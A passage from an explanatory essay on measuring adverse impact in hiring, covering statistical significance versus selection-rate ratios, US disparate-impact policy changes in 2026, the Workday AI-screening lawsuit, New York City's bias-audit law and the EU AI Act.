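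Neither test is wrong, because they measure different things. The ratio measures the size of the gap, and the number of standard deviations measures how hard the gap would be to explain by chance. Three hires out of ten might well be bad luck, and the Guidelines allow for small numbers. But a result of 1.3 standard deviations doesn't show that the firm treats believers fairly, because a gap of 20 points would often produce the same result.

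Very large datasets cause the reverse problem. With a million applications, half from each group, and an overall selection rate of 25%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the groups' selection rates is more than two standard deviations. When software screens applicants on that scale, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so a court has to decide how large a gap must be to matter.

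### Groups below 2%

Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year, but only for groups that make up at least 2% of the area's labour force or of the relevant workforce. Title VII also protects members of smaller groups, so they can still sue.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules similarly allow the auditor to exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculations. The auditor must then justify the exclusion and publish the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate, or scoring rate if the tool gives scores, so a reader can still work out the ratio. The law also requires figures for combinations of sex and ethnicity, which often make up less than 2% of the data.

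A percentage threshold is a poor way to screen out unreliable selection rates. In an audit of 200 applicants, a category can reach 2% with only four people, too few for a reliable selection rate. In an audit of a million, a category of 1.9% has 19,000 people, enough to estimate a selection rate of about 25% to within one percentage point. A minimum number of people would make more sense. Under the current rules, members of the smallest groups get the least help.

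### US federal policy at the end of 2026

The US government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give them low priority. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate-impact theory. ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule for schools in July 2026.

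On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, as the law firm Felhaber explains in *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because unequal outcomes could make employers liable regardless of their likely intent.

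*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes what the office would replace those rules with. Disparate impact would cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. Claimants would have to show "robust causality", meaning that the practice itself, rather than outside factors or other practices, produced the gap.

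On that reading, a gap in selection rates would prove much less than before, and evidence of a direct effect would matter more. An experiment in which the same application does worse under a Black-sounding name is far better evidence of likely intent than a difference in hiring rates. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older view. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. That test doesn't depend on intent, and Δ doesn't measure whether a device meets it.

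The opinion binds only the EEOC, as another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If these include the Uniform Guidelines, rescinding them would end the four-fifths rule's official standing, though courts could still use it.

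The agency has also voted to propose ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). Without these reports, regulators would find it harder to know even a group's share of an employer's staff, which both the standard-deviation tests and the 2% threshold require.

### The Workday case

Private claimants are therefore testing the law. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its screening tools rejected him more than 100 times. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, and his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the claimants say could have revealed his race. The judge let the disparate impact claim proceed but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate,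 Seek Class Action*, 2026).

In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss later additions to the suit, without deciding whether the software discriminates. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California law can apply to Workday's screening of people outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

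Workday replied that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. In causal terms, Workday is claiming that protected traits have no direct effect. Even if that's true, it doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim, just as it wouldn't for a company that required diplomas. It doesn't answer the disability claim either, because a gap in work history, which ordinarily appears on a résumé, can result from illness.

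The two sides are now arguing over whether the claimants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case that concerns age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings of 10 November. Workday says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the claimants do not yet have even an observed disparity by age, let alone an effect of age.

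Workday also says that claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing these reports cannot show how the practice affects selection rates, which is the causal question in law. People who got the job have little reason to join the suit, so the declarations will describe rejections at both kinds of employer regardless of the practice's effect. Comparing selection rates would require records of everyone who applied to these employers. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

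An auditor with access to the software could fill part of the gap in the evidence by submitting the same résumés with different graduation years. Like any correspondence audit, this experiment would miss older applicants who lose out because the tool rewards something that older people tend to lack.

### New York and the EU

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen candidates. They must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio for the tools. The audit compares only observed outcomes.

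For tools that give scores, the group's size affects the result indirectly, through the median. The auditor counts the share of each category that scores above the median for everyone in the data. Half of all applicants are above it whatever the tool does, as at the college with a fixed number of places. Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and a tool takes 11 points off one group. If the group is a tenth of the applicants, the median is 48.9, and 40.1% of the group and 51.1% of the others are above it, a ratio of 0.78. If the group is half of the applicants, the median falls to 44.5 and the ratio rises to 0.80. A reader who applied the four-fifths rule would fail the tool in the first case and narrowly pass it in the second, though it takes off 11 points in both.

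Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the state comptroller examined the city's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

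The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act doesn't say which measure to use. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July postpones the high-risk duties for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027. The directives on direct and indirect discrimination already apply, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

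### What would Δ = 0 show a court?

If the causal model is right and the estimate is precise, Δ = 0 shows that the attribute does not, on average, cause the gap in the records. This can be a strong reply when the other side asks a court to infer intent from statistics, as the government did in *Hazelwood*. The honest firm could use this result to explain how it hired no believers without considering religion.

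A Δ of zero would not defeat a disparate-impact claim against the same firm, for the reason given above. It would not rule out disparate treatment either, because a penalty can coexist with an advantage elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state had used a written test to choose candidates for promotion, and 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. It then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The state argued that the final result favoured Black candidates, but the Court held that Title VII protects the individuals who failed the test as well as the group. A firm that marks believers down and offsets this by rewarding voluntary work would face the same problem if it relied on a Δ of zero.

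An average effect of zero also does not rule out effects on individual decisions. In the name-swap audit by Gao and colleagues, four of the models released since 2024 had no significant racial gap, but each of these models gave different answers within at least 547 of its 24,024 pairs (2.3%). A rejected applicant could reasonably ask whether theirs was one of those pairs. A yes would not prove racial discrimination unless swaps between two names of the same race changed fewer results, so a court should want to see the rates for both kinds of swap.

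Regulators can decide how much weight to give such tests. Under Connecticut's 2026 law, which Mills also describes, an employer can't escape a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but good results do not guarantee that the employer will win. That seems right for a test of Δ. An employer who reports a Δ of zero should also have to report the interval around it, which can be very wide when the group is small.
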